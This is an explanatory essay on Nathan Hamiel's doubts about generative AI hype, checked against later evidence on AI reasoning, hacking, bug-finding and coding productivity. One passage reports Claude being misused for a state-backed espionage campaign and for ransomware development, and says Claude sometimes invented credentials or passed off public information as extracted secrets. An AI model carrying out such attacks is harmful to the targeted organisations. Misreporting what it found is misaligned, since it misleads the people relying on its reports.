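# Nathan Hamiel's Skepticism of AI Capability Claims and Generative AI Hype

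## Who Nathan Hamiel is and how he says AI hype spreads

Nathan Hamiel is a computer security researcher who has argued since 2023 that vendors, journalists and social media overstate what generative AI can do. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or program code on request. It reached a mass public through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022. Hamiel says the claims made for the technology are wrong, but his larger complaint is that organisations believe them, put the technology into products too early and then guard against the wrong dangers.

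Hamiel has worked in security for nearly 25 years, according to his Black Hat (2025) AI summit biography. Black Hat is a long-running series of conferences where researchers present newly found weaknesses in software and hardware. Hamiel sits on its review board and leads the track for AI, machine learning and data science. He is Senior Director, Research, at Kudelski Security, where he heads the fundamental and applied research team, according to the company's staff page, *Nathan Hamiel*. He also writes a personal blog, Perilous Tech, and on his profile at the social network Mastodon he lists "the overabundance of tech overoptimism" among the dangers he spends time thinking about.

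Hamiel often speaks publicly about hype. Decipher (2023), a security news site, had him on its podcast to separate AI hype from reality. In the Down the Security Rabbithole Podcast episode *Don't Believe All the Cyber Hype*, the hosts described his outlook as a strange mix of scepticism and optimism. Kudelski Security announced that he would hold a public conversation about "often overhyped" AI assistants at Black Hat in August 2025 with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI.

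Most of his career has been at service providers, firms that do security work for many clients. In July 2025 he told the host of Facets.cloud's *AI x DevOps*, a podcast for software engineers, that this keeps him honest because he can compare any claim he hears with what he sees across his own customers. Reviewing submissions for Black Hat also shows him where researchers are making progress and where they are stuck. His experience is broader than that of most commentators on AI, but outsiders cannot check what his customers told him, and firms that pay for security advice are not a random sample of firms that use AI.

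Hamiel's employer, Kudelski Security, belongs to the Kudelski Group, a Swiss company that also protects pay-television broadcasts. Kudelski Security sells security advice and "managed detection and response", a service that watches clients' systems for intruders and deals with them. According to Kudelski Group's *2026 Half Year Results* (2026), advisory bookings rose 24% from the first half of 2025, which the company attributed partly to a greater focus on "AI native" security services. Bookings for managed detection, which the company had strengthened with AI, rose 69%. So Hamiel's employer earns money both when companies worry about AI's weaknesses and when they buy defences that use AI. It benefits from the view that AI is useful to defenders and risky inside other firms' products. That doesn't make the view false, and the AI companies he criticises have a stake in the opposite view, but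 it is a reason to give his evidence more weight than his unsupported claims.

### Four terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce text or code in response to input. It builds its answer piece by piece, choosing likely continuations with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. ChatGPT is an application built around such a model.

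An AI agent is an LLM connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as write. *Agentic AI and Security*, an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, contrasts agents with plain LLMs, which take in text and return text. Agents read from many more sources and can trigger actions with side effects. A coding agent, for instance, will read a project's source code and configuration files, usually without telling the user.

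A hallucination is output that reads fluently but is false or made up. In a conversation with Facets.cloud, Hamiel gave the example of a model denying that George Washington was the first president of the United States. He answers the objection that humans make mistakes too by saying that human mistakes are predictable. They come from tiredness or from work beyond a person's skill, and they multiply as a task gets harder, so a manager can plan for them. An LLM can fail for no visible reason on a question of any difficulty. Hamiel also said in the same conversation that performance drops drastically as problems grow more complex, so his point must be that an easy task doesn't guarantee a correct answer, which makes it hard to know where to put checks.

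A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can try to get into or influence it. A chatbot that only answers questions has a fairly small attack surface. If it also has access to a mailbox and can forward and delete messages, a stranger can try to influence what it does through any incoming message.

### From demonstration to consensus

Hamiel (2023) set out his account of hype in *Misconceptions and Realities of ChatGPT and Cybersecurity* on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. ChatGPT could do little at the time beyond producing text, but according to headlines it was turning amateur criminals into capable hackers, and some pundits considered LLMs as important as the printing press. Hamiel's explanation of where such claims came from starts in the laboratory.

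Someone shows that an LLM can do something under favourable conditions. For example, researchers got ChatGPT to write malware that evaded endpoint detection, the monitoring software that companies install on their computers. Hamiel looked at the details and found them less alarming than the summary. The code was typically in something like Python, which malware authors don't usually choose, and the researchers had needed a good deal of trial and error to get it. He called this great research but said it wasn't an example of what criminals were doing.

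Those details tend to get lost when the result leaves the laboratory. Writers who have never used the tools cover it by repeating talking points from other articles, whose writers may have done the same. Hamiel calls this circular reporting. It can make a claim look better supported than it is even if no one lies, because a reader who sees the claim in ten places will naturally count ten findings, though all ten may trace back to a single experiment or to none.

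Claims that are repeated often enough then seem widely accepted, creating what Hamiel calls "a strange false consensus". To explain why it takes hold, he cites an observation from *The Chaos Machine*, the journalist Max Fisher's book on social media, that people who believe a matter is settled tend to adopt the view themselves. People also have an incentive to repeat the claims, because nobody loses standing by saying what everyone else is saying. When today's systems plainly cannot do what the headlines promise, commentators resort to guesses, often that a bigger model will be able to.

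Hamiel's account of the press is plausible but thin. He names no offending article, gives no figures, and doesn't trace any claim from experiment to headline, so the account rests on his impression of the coverage as a practitioner. Sceptical lines also spread from writer to writer by the same mechanism, just as easily, and "stochastic parrots", a critics' label for LLMs that he uses in the same piece, was already becoming a talking point itself.

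A more serious limit is that how a belief spread does not show whether it is true. A journalist who has never used a tool may still be right about it if the demonstration everyone copied was an early sign of what later models would do routinely. Circular reporting is a good reason to check what the original experiment established, but not to assume that nothing will come of it.

Hamiel sees a similar loop forming among AI models. People publish what LLMs write, some of it ends up in the text developers use to train new models, and nobody can reliably filter it out. He worried about this in 2023, and later wrote a blog post on how hallucinated data could come to be treated as fact. He illustrated the problem for Facets.cloud with a car owner at a vehicle registry, where the clerk insists that the owner's car, parked outside, belongs to someone else because the computer says so. He said he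 didn't know whether models get worse when they are trained on other models' output, and noted that published papers disagree.

### Sellers, influencers and first impressions

In his 2023 account, Hamiel mostly blamed people who write about AI, but by 2025 he had more to say about the people who sell it. He told Facets.cloud that listeners should treat what an AI company's chief executive says as marketing, because the executive has an interest in convincing them. He also had little trust in benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare their models, because he thought developers aim at the tests, which may not resemble the work a customer wants done. In The AI Summit's *Industry Veteran Nathan Hamiel Discusses AI Security Challenges and Opportunities* (2025), he recommended conferences because, he said, people struggling with the same tools give a truer picture than social media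 posts or marketing claims.

Hamiel describes a cycle that repeats on social media with each new model. For a couple of days after the release, influencers post the astonishing things it has done. Then other users post what it couldn't do, such as get through a game of chess, and the failures look much like those of the previous model. Hamiel admits that LLMs can impress him at first too. He sometimes asks one for a paragraph he needs for work and initially thinks the result is pretty good, but on a second reading he finds that it missed his points. He adjusts the request and tries again. By then he could have written the paragraph himself, and he usually ends up doing so.

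This changes the theory more than he acknowledges. In 2023 the problem was that people repeated claims about tools they had not used. Here they have used the tools and are still fooled, at least for a few days, so this kind of hype can spread without journalists. They are fooled because a fluent answer makes a strong first impression and its faults take time to find.

### What he grants

None of this makes Hamiel an opponent of the technology. In 2023 Hamiel described himself as "tech agnostic", neither loving nor hating any technology, and said his job was to help people innovate with whatever they prefer. He was optimistic about machine learning in security, for the practical reason that the work produces far more data than human beings can read. He also listed jobs that LLMs do well:

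- summarising and parsing text
- writing documentation
- making sense of code that somebody has deliberately obscured
- producing small programs quickly

He added that they were already good at several of these before ChatGPT, and that users need enough experience to notice when the output is wrong.

Hamiel's own team builds with LLMs. It has worked with agents that write and run code, and it made Fuzzomatic, a tool for fuzzing programs written in Rust. Fuzzing means feeding a program many unexpected inputs to see what breaks. It finds real flaws, but many developers skip it because someone first has to write "fuzz targets", short pieces of code that pass the inputs to the right parts of the program. Fuzzomatic, which extends earlier work by Google, uses an LLM to generate the targets from the application's structure, metadata and readme files, then runs the fuzzing automatically. Hamiel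 reported great results to Facets.cloud, though without figures, and said the clearest benefits so far come from using LLMs to assist conventional security tools in this way. He doubts that LLMs will become artificial general intelligence, a system that can do whatever a human can, but he considers the question "almost irrelevant" for someone with a job to get done.

Hamiel's remedy for hype is hands-on testing. He told The AI Summit that newcomers to AI security should use the tools themselves and learn what they are good and bad at; for a security researcher, whatever a tool does badly is also a place to start looking for flaws. In 2023 he advised companies to run their own experiments on their own use cases, because small successes elsewhere rarely carry over to real conditions. He has since seen projects work at one organisation and fail at another, often because getting the right data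 to the AI was harder than the AI part itself.

This advice is sensible but harder to follow than it seems. A quick trial produces the kind of first impression Hamiel warns about, so the experimenter has to measure something. Results also go out of date. Someone who tested GPT-4 carefully in March 2023 learned little about the models of 2026. Hamiel limited several of his early verdicts to what the tools could do "today", so quoting them now requires the same caution.

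### Why the hype matters to him

Hamiel argues that people act on exaggerated claims about AI, which is probably why the claims concern him as much as they do. Overstated capabilities lead to early deployment. He told The AI Summit that hype has pressured vendors into adding generative AI to their products without dealing with the risks, which leaves their customers exposed. This creates vulnerabilities, some new and some that the industry thought it had largely dealt with, and his team presented a collection of them at Black Hat in 2025. Hype also draws defenders' attention to the wrong threats. In 2023 the articles were about criminals using ChatGPT, while Hamiel thought the largest risk was companies building LLMs into their own applications.

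Some of these steps could hold even if others failed. If LLMs proved far more capable than Hamiel allowed, his account of the hype would be weaker, but his warning about deployment might be stronger, because companies give a capable agent more access than a clumsy one, and an attacker who can steer it gains more. The charge of misplaced priorities is more fragile because it holds only if attackers armed with AI are the smaller danger, which depends on how good the models are at hacking.

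## His doubts about AI reasoning and AI hacking, and how they have held up

Hamiel set out most of his technical doubts in the March 2023 post. He denied that GPT-4's exam results showed reasoning, that ChatGPT made attackers more dangerous, and that it could find flaws in code as well as existing tools do. Some of these claims described only the AI tools available at the time. Others, especially the one about reasoning, suggested a limit that would also apply to later models of the same kind. Evidence from later models can refute such a limit, but not an accurate description of GPT-4.

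### Reasoning and memorization

When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it reported high scores on professional exams, including the US bar exam. Hamiel attributed much of this to memorization, meaning that the model reproduced material from its training instead of working out the answers. A model trained on a large part of the public web has probably seen many exam questions along with their answers. As evidence, he wrote that GPT-4 gets a question wrong if someone rephrases it. Even high scores achieved without memorization would have meant little to him, because security professionals spend their days applying what they know to particular situations, not answering questions from the CISSP, a certification exam in their field.

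He gave no figures for the rephrasing effect, and he concluded more from it than it shows. If rephrasing lowers a score, some of the original answers probably came from memory, but the others may not have.

A cleaner test is to give the model problems that cannot have been in its training data. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the puzzle test ARC-AGI for this purpose. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to Chollet's summary, quoted by Willison (2024), a programmer who logs AI news, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released more than a year after Hamiel's post, scored 5%. Those scores fit Hamiel's description of the models of his day fairly well. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on puzzles that the organisers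 had not published. It had trained on the public practice puzzles, which have the same format but different answers.

Programming contests offer a similar check, since the organisers write new problems each time. In September 2025 a Google model solved 10 of the 12 problems at the world finals of the main university contest, within the same five-hour limit as the human teams. OpenAI also entered a model, and Willison (2025) reported that a company researcher had confirmed it could run its own code but had no internet access.

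The clearest counterexample is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Claude could not have memorized the proof, because nobody had proved the hypothesis in the previous 167 years.

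Fluent writing can't explain this result either. A prose proof might persuade its readers and still hide a gap, but this one was written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Someone who shares Hamiel's doubt could answer that Claude recombined techniques it had memorized. Claude certainly drew on known mathematics, but so do human mathematicians, and combining known results to settle an open question is what people normally mean by reasoning. Alpöge did guide the approach, but added, in remarks the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

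The memorization argument is therefore wrong as a claim about what LLMs can do at all. A weaker version survives, because the proof shows that a model can go beyond its training data, not that it does so in any given answer. Mathematics in Lean is unusual because the checker rejects a bad step at once, so a model can fail many times and keep only what passes. Legal briefs have no such checker, and neither do judgments about which of a company's systems to protect first. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, three researchers who expect AI to change society more slowly than its capabilities grow, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Much of the security work that Hamiel contrasted with exam questions is open-ended. His doubt still applies there, but it is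 now about whether anyone can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

Hamiel did not retreat to this version. In August 2025, he and Marcus wrote in *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare* that LLMs "don't ever fully understand the data they are leveraging", and advised developers to treat coding agents as "lazy, intoxicated robots". The advice is reasonable for anyone deciding how closely to supervise a tool. The claim about understanding is harder to assess because they don't say what a model would have to do to count as understanding.

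### Whether bigger models would help

In 2023 Hamiel also asked whether a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns, would solve the problems he saw. He thought they ran "far deeper than scale", and that some might have no solution in this kind of model. In July 2025 he told Facets.cloud that progress was starting to plateau. He said anyone who used the tools would see linear improvement at best, not the exponential progress that influencers claimed. More data and chips might help a bit, he thought, but LLMs needed a new innovation to advance.

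He was mostly right about model size. OpenAI got from GPT-4o's 5% on ARC-AGI to o3's 75.7% by training o3 to work through a problem at length before answering, not simply by building a larger model. Extra computing power did help, but it was expensive. According to figures Willison quoted, using 172 times as much computing power raised o3's score from 75.7% to 87.5%.

Hamiel was wrong about the plateau. He announced it seven months after o3's result, two months before the programming contest and sixteen months before the Riemann proof. This may partly be because he judged by his own work, which included writing paragraphs for his employer, where progress was probably less striking than in mathematics or programming. It is hard to judge whether he was right to call for a new innovation, because almost any later advance can count as one.

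### Attackers

Hamiel was more careful about attackers. He wrote that ChatGPT was not, "as of today", letting people operate above their skill level, because it confidently made mistakes. Anyone who wanted a larger program had to rephrase requests, correct the output and fit the pieces together, and only someone with experience could tell when a piece was wrong. Amateurs would therefore get stuck where they always had. He noted that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reached a similar assessment. He also argued that if the tools made attackers much more capable, the effect would already be visible, and nobody was seeing it.

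That last argument was weak even in 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old and criminals had hardly had time to adopt it. The argument from mistakes is better, but it depends on a person doing the checking. An agent that runs its own code and reads the error messages can do some of the checking itself.

In a 2026 case, SpecterOps, a firm that simulates attacks for its clients, used an LLM to generate throwaway tools for those exercises. According to a summary by PentesterLab (2026), a training platform for security testers, the first attempt looked plausible but did not work, and seeing why took expertise. The output became reliable only after the team had built tests around the model and made it check its work against a real system. Skill still mattered, but the team applied it once, in building the tests, and the model could then do much of the correcting.

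Criminal cases followed a similar course. In an August 2025 threat intelligence report, Anthropic described a person selling ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) who apparently could not have built its core parts without Claude. This person was operating above their skill level, which Hamiel had said wasn't happening.

Three months later Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), concluding that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Claude sometimes reported login details that it had invented, or presented public information as a secret it had extracted, and Anthropic regarded such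 errors as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. The attackers were presumably skilled already, so Claude mainly saved them labour. Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic holds the logs, but a company has little obvious reason to invent a report of spies misusing its product.

Hamiel's doubts about malware date from the same early period and rested on laboratory demonstrations in unsuitable programming languages. By November 2026, Zorz was interviewing a security researcher about how analysts can recognise AI-written malware (*What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, 2026). *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) surveys how LLMs perform in authorised attacks on a client's systems and also covers their use by malicious actors. It explains LLMs' success at penetration testing in almost the opposite way to Hamiel, saying that much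 of the work is matching patterns under uncertainty, which suits them, and that access to a capable model is cheap.

Hamiel's claim about phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to click a link or give up a password, is the best tested. He argued that a good phishing email copies the layout and logos of an official one, which ChatGPT didn't do, and that an attacker would get further with a real email and a translation tool. ChatGPT's safeguards also got in the way, and he cited some data showing that people still wrote better phishing emails than ChatGPT did.

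Fred Heiding and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They sent emails to 101 participants in four groups and counted how many clicked the link:

| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular: generic phishing emails | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI without human help | 54% |
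| AI with a person checking | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the trial can't show that AI and experts are exactly equal, but the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be explained by chance. The researchers also found a marked improvement on similar studies from the year before, so Hamiel's data may well have been right when he cited them. But he misjudged where an LLM would be useful. He was thinking of mass mailings that imitate a bank or an employer, whereas the AI in the trial researched each recipient and wrote them a personalized message. The information it gathered was accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

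By August 2026, the claim that Hamiel had rejected was the common view in his own field. In *AI agents are teaming up. People should too*, a report for Mastercard from that year's Black Hat conference, Fowler (2026) wrote that AI was "supercharging cyberattacks". Such agreement is no better evidence than it was in 2023, and some of the claims in circulation were poor. In *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About*, Jericho (2026) objected to a paper by security professionals that said attackers now exploit new flaws within minutes. Jericho thought the figure almost certainly came from a single project, the Zeroday Clock, whose method had at least one serious fault. Hamiel had complained about much the same kind of circular reporting. The documented cases and the phishing trial are stronger evidence, and they count against his view.

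### Finding flaws

Hamiel called using ChatGPT to look for vulnerabilities "incredibly hit or miss". It could sometimes find some common mistakes in common programming languages, but at other times it missed them. Since dedicated security tools were more accurate, he wondered why people talked so much about using ChatGPT this way.

Within nine months of Hamiel's post, his own team had found a use for LLMs in this work, a fuzzing tool presented in December 2023 in *Introducing Fuzzomatic* (Amiet, 2023). Google's AI-aided fuzzing had exposed 26 flaws by November 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. Another Google team had just found its first flaw with an agent that works more like a human researcher, but it conceded that fuzzing would remain at least as effective overall, so Hamiel's ranking of the tools still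 held twenty months after his post.

Hamiel partly revised his view in July 2025. He told Facets.cloud that LLMs were a useful aid to conventional tools, but that only some flaws are easy to spot, such as SQL injection, where a program pastes a user's text straight into a database command. Others require an understanding of what the application is for, or of how data moves through a large program, and he expected those to take time. That month he also told The AI Summit that people had spent the past year experimenting with offensive uses of AI, such as looking for vulnerabilities in source code and in running applications. In 2023 he had seen little point in the subject. He still thought the flaws that companies create by adopting AI were the bigger change.

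A test from the following month supported him. The security company ULTRARED ran an LLM-based system and its own conventional scanner against the same targets. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) reported that the scanner found nearly 100 vulnerabilities, while the AI produced many false alarms and often triggered a real flaw without detecting it. ULTRARED has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the scanner, but the AI's weakness in judging results is the one Hamiel had described.

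This changed in early 2026. Willison (2026) drew attention to an account by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, of how it used Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix hundreds of vulnerabilities. Mozilla wrote that only months earlier, AI-generated bug reports had been known mostly as "unwanted slop". Irregular, a company that tests how AI models behave in attack scenarios, found three previously unknown flaws in two widely available programs without looking for any, while making its tests more realistic (*The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*).

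"Hit or miss" still fairly describes the results of pointing an LLM at a body of code without further checks. Techzine's *No Mythos, no problem* warns that this gives inconsistent, generic findings, perhaps even with the strongest models, and cites complaints by Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, about false and duplicate reports. The successful projects add a step that tests each suspected flaw. JKU's *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs*, a post from an Austrian university institute, recommends having agents write and run a small demonstration of each one, so that human reviewers see only flaws that a machine has triggered. The post concludes that current LLMs work best where an automatic check exists. Kapoor and colleagues describe the same divide between tasks that are easy to verify and tasks that aren't. Bug-finding improved so fast because much of it turned out to be verifiable.

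### Exploiting flaws and fixing them

A flaw does harm only if someone can turn it into a working attack, known as an exploit. Anthropic's Mythos model stood out for its ability to exploit flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in this ability, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

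Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that took part in Glasswing, saw the same pattern. When its engineers ran other leading models through the same set-up, the models found a fair number of the bugs Mythos had found. But they would describe an interesting bug and stop, leaving open whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos could combine several minor bugs, the kind companies leave in a backlog, into one serious attack. Nebelwelt's *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a security researcher's blog post, also described an immense improvement across leading models within three or four months. Hamiel's 2023 writing did not anticipate this. He had discussed whether an LLM could spot a flaw and whether it could write malware, but not the step in between, exploiting the flaw.

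Anthropic expects the advantage to go to whichever side makes better use of such models. It writes that this could be attackers in the short term, if AI companies release the models carelessly, and defenders in the long term. The figures for 2026 don't yet show which side has benefited more. By mid-November the year's count of recorded vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, as the technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. That number includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and it doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI.

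Fixes have lagged far behind discoveries. Six weeks into Glasswing, Risky Business' *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reported that Anthropic and its partners had found 23,019 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. They rated 6,202 as serious or suspected they were, and had confirmed over 1,500 of those. Maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after such projects, had patched almost 100. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). That is a fix rate of about 4%.

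Smaller efforts have done better. One researcher, scadastrangelove (2026), used agents to search software written in Rust and confirmed 63 findings by triggering each one. Of 71 reports sent to maintainers, 33 had led to a fix or another resolution by August. The security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on open-source projects with OpenAI and submitted 64 proposed code changes, of which maintainers had accepted 37 by late June. PentesterLab thinks it mattered that the team delivered patches with its bug reports. A report alone leaves the maintainer to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, write the fix and make sure the flaw doesn't return. These projects were also far smaller than Glasswing, and maintainers get through a larger share of reports when they receive fewer.

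Hamiel had pointed to this bottleneck in July 2025. He told Facets.cloud that people were flooding bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, with AI-generated reports of flaws that didn't exist. Somebody still had to check whether each reported flaw was real and what a fix would do to the product. He was talking about false reports, but accurate ones take up the same people's time, and by late 2026 thousands of accurate reports were waiting.

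## His doubts about productivity gains from AI coding tools

Hamiel expects companies that use AI coding tools to run into a bottleneck like the one open-source maintainers face, because the tools speed up one part of the job and the rest can't keep up. His two arguments about this concern different uses of AI.

Hamiel's older argument is about applications that call an LLM while they run. At the Agile + DevOps East conference in 2023, he criticised handing more and more of an application's functions to LLMs. He warned that developers might end up with less reliable code that is harder to troubleshoot and fix. They would also build up technical debt, the extra work a team creates for later by choosing a quick solution now.

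If a developer writes the rules for a program that sorts customer complaints by urgency, the same complaint always gets the same result, and someone can trace a wrong result to a faulty rule. If an LLM does the sorting, the result may vary from one run to the next. The developer can reword the prompt, but that may break cases that used to work. The argument is weaker for jobs where nobody could have written adequate rules, which often include reading free text.

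Hamiel also told Facets.cloud in July 2025 that developers who use an LLM to write code were "trading one set of challenges for another" rather than getting a hundredfold gain. They save time on writing and then spend it on debugging, or on getting the new code to work inside a larger application. He accepted that the tools bring some gain and that a developer might reasonably prefer debugging to writing. He also mentioned problems that a security scanner won't catch. An assistant may pull in several libraries (ready-made packages of code) that all do the same thing, or write code that takes more steps than it needs.

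### The DORA surveys

The podcast's host, Rohit Raveendran, brought up DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software professionals about how their teams build and release software. He said that people reported higher personal productivity, but that the effect on valuable work and finished features was negligible or even negative. Hamiel agreed and attributed some of this to "vibes". He said that feeling productive is different from being productive, and that companies lack good measures of actual productivity.

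The latest DORA report at the time was the one for 2024. It estimated what went with a 25% increase in AI adoption:

- individual productivity 2.1% higher
- time spent on valuable work 2.6% lower
- delivery throughput, roughly how quickly teams get changes to users, 1.5% lower
- delivery stability, which falls when releases fail and need repair, 7.2% lower

Raveendran's summary was about right, although the report measured time spent on valuable work, not the number of features. The effects are small, except for the one on stability. All of them are based on what respondents said about themselves and their teams, so the survey is poor evidence for Hamiel's point about feelings.

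The 2025 report, published two months after the interview, put AI adoption at 90%. By then, adoption was linked to higher throughput but still to lower stability. The summary Hamiel had agreed with was therefore soon out of date on throughput.

### Why faster coding may not mean faster delivery

A developer saves work in small steps called commits and bundles them into a pull request, a proposed change for colleagues to review. If they approve it, they merge it into the main program. The team then tests the program, fixes what fails and eventually releases a new version.

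Writing code takes up 25 to 35% of the software development cycle, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (Dubach, 2026). If it takes 30 hours of a 100-hour project, a tool that doubles coding speed cuts the project to 85 hours, making the team about 18% faster. A tool that wrote the code instantly would cut the project to 70 hours, a gain of 43%. Both gains assume that the other 70 hours stay the same. Those hours may grow if AI-written code takes longer to review, or shrink if AI also helps with reviewing and testing.

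### How much faster individual developers work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known experiment on the coding stage, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. In the experiment, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

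This supports Hamiel's distinction much better than the DORA surveys do. In *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, Thomas (2026) notes that some slot machines play celebratory noises when a 20-cent bet returns 15 cents, and she thinks large amounts of new code can have the same effect on a programmer. This is an analogy rather than a finding, but it would explain why the developers' impressions didn't change after they had done the work.

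METR measured the slowdown with tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. It began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI than without it for ten developers from the first trial, and 4% less for 47 new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero.

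METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take a person twenty. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. By the end of 2025 AI was probably speeding these developers up, but METR can't tell by how much.

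Surveys don't settle how much AI tools raise productivity. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected a gap, because AI makes it easy to build things that aren't very important, such as an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data. It also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

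The newest experiment avoids the problem of finding people willing to work without AI by giving it to everyone. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The result shows how quickly a productivity figure goes out of date when the model changes, though it can't show the gain over working without AI.

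### From pull requests to releases

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), Hao He, Shyam Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had called in June 2025 for merged pull requests per engineer to double within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

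The doubling took ten months, and AI may not account for all of it, because developers chose when to start using the tools. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, not 2.09. Output rose by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, an increase too small to rule out chance. METR's first trial used mature projects, so the two studies disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers.

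Pull requests at the firm tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Automated review took over much of the work, and the share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

Hamiel's argument suggests that faulty code should have increased as a result, but the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. Hao He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reverts include only mistakes that somebody notices and chooses to undo, so slower damage could still be building up. The researchers treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry because the firm also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new repositories.

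Human review is also declining in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found less human review where there were more signs of automation. For contributors it classed as "fleet operators", the share of pull requests with a human review fell from only about 50% before AI agents were in use to below 30%.

Human review could hold everything up at firms that kept it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents raised the amount of code by 20 to 30%, depending on the measure, but reviews took longer and more changes came back for revision. They found no significant rise in the number of tasks or projects that firms completed, and could rule out an increase in output of more than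 12%. Hamiel had described something close to this a year earlier.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured each stage separately for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. If every measure stands at 100 before adoption, these are the levels after a developer has adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents:

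| Measure | Level after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 1,730 |
| Files changed | 390 |
| Commits | 280 |
| Pull requests | 250 |
| Projects worked on | 150 |
| Releases | 130 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rises by 180% and releases by 30%, so each release now takes about 2.15 times as much coding activity as before (280/130). The extra activity isn't necessarily waste, because a release may contain more than it used to.

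The ratio also counts autonomous agents on only one side. The 280 includes their commits, but the researchers didn't estimate their effect on releases because the agents can't publish a release themselves. Without the agents, commits stand at about 240 and the ratio falls to 1.85, which still leaves a large gap between coding and releasing.

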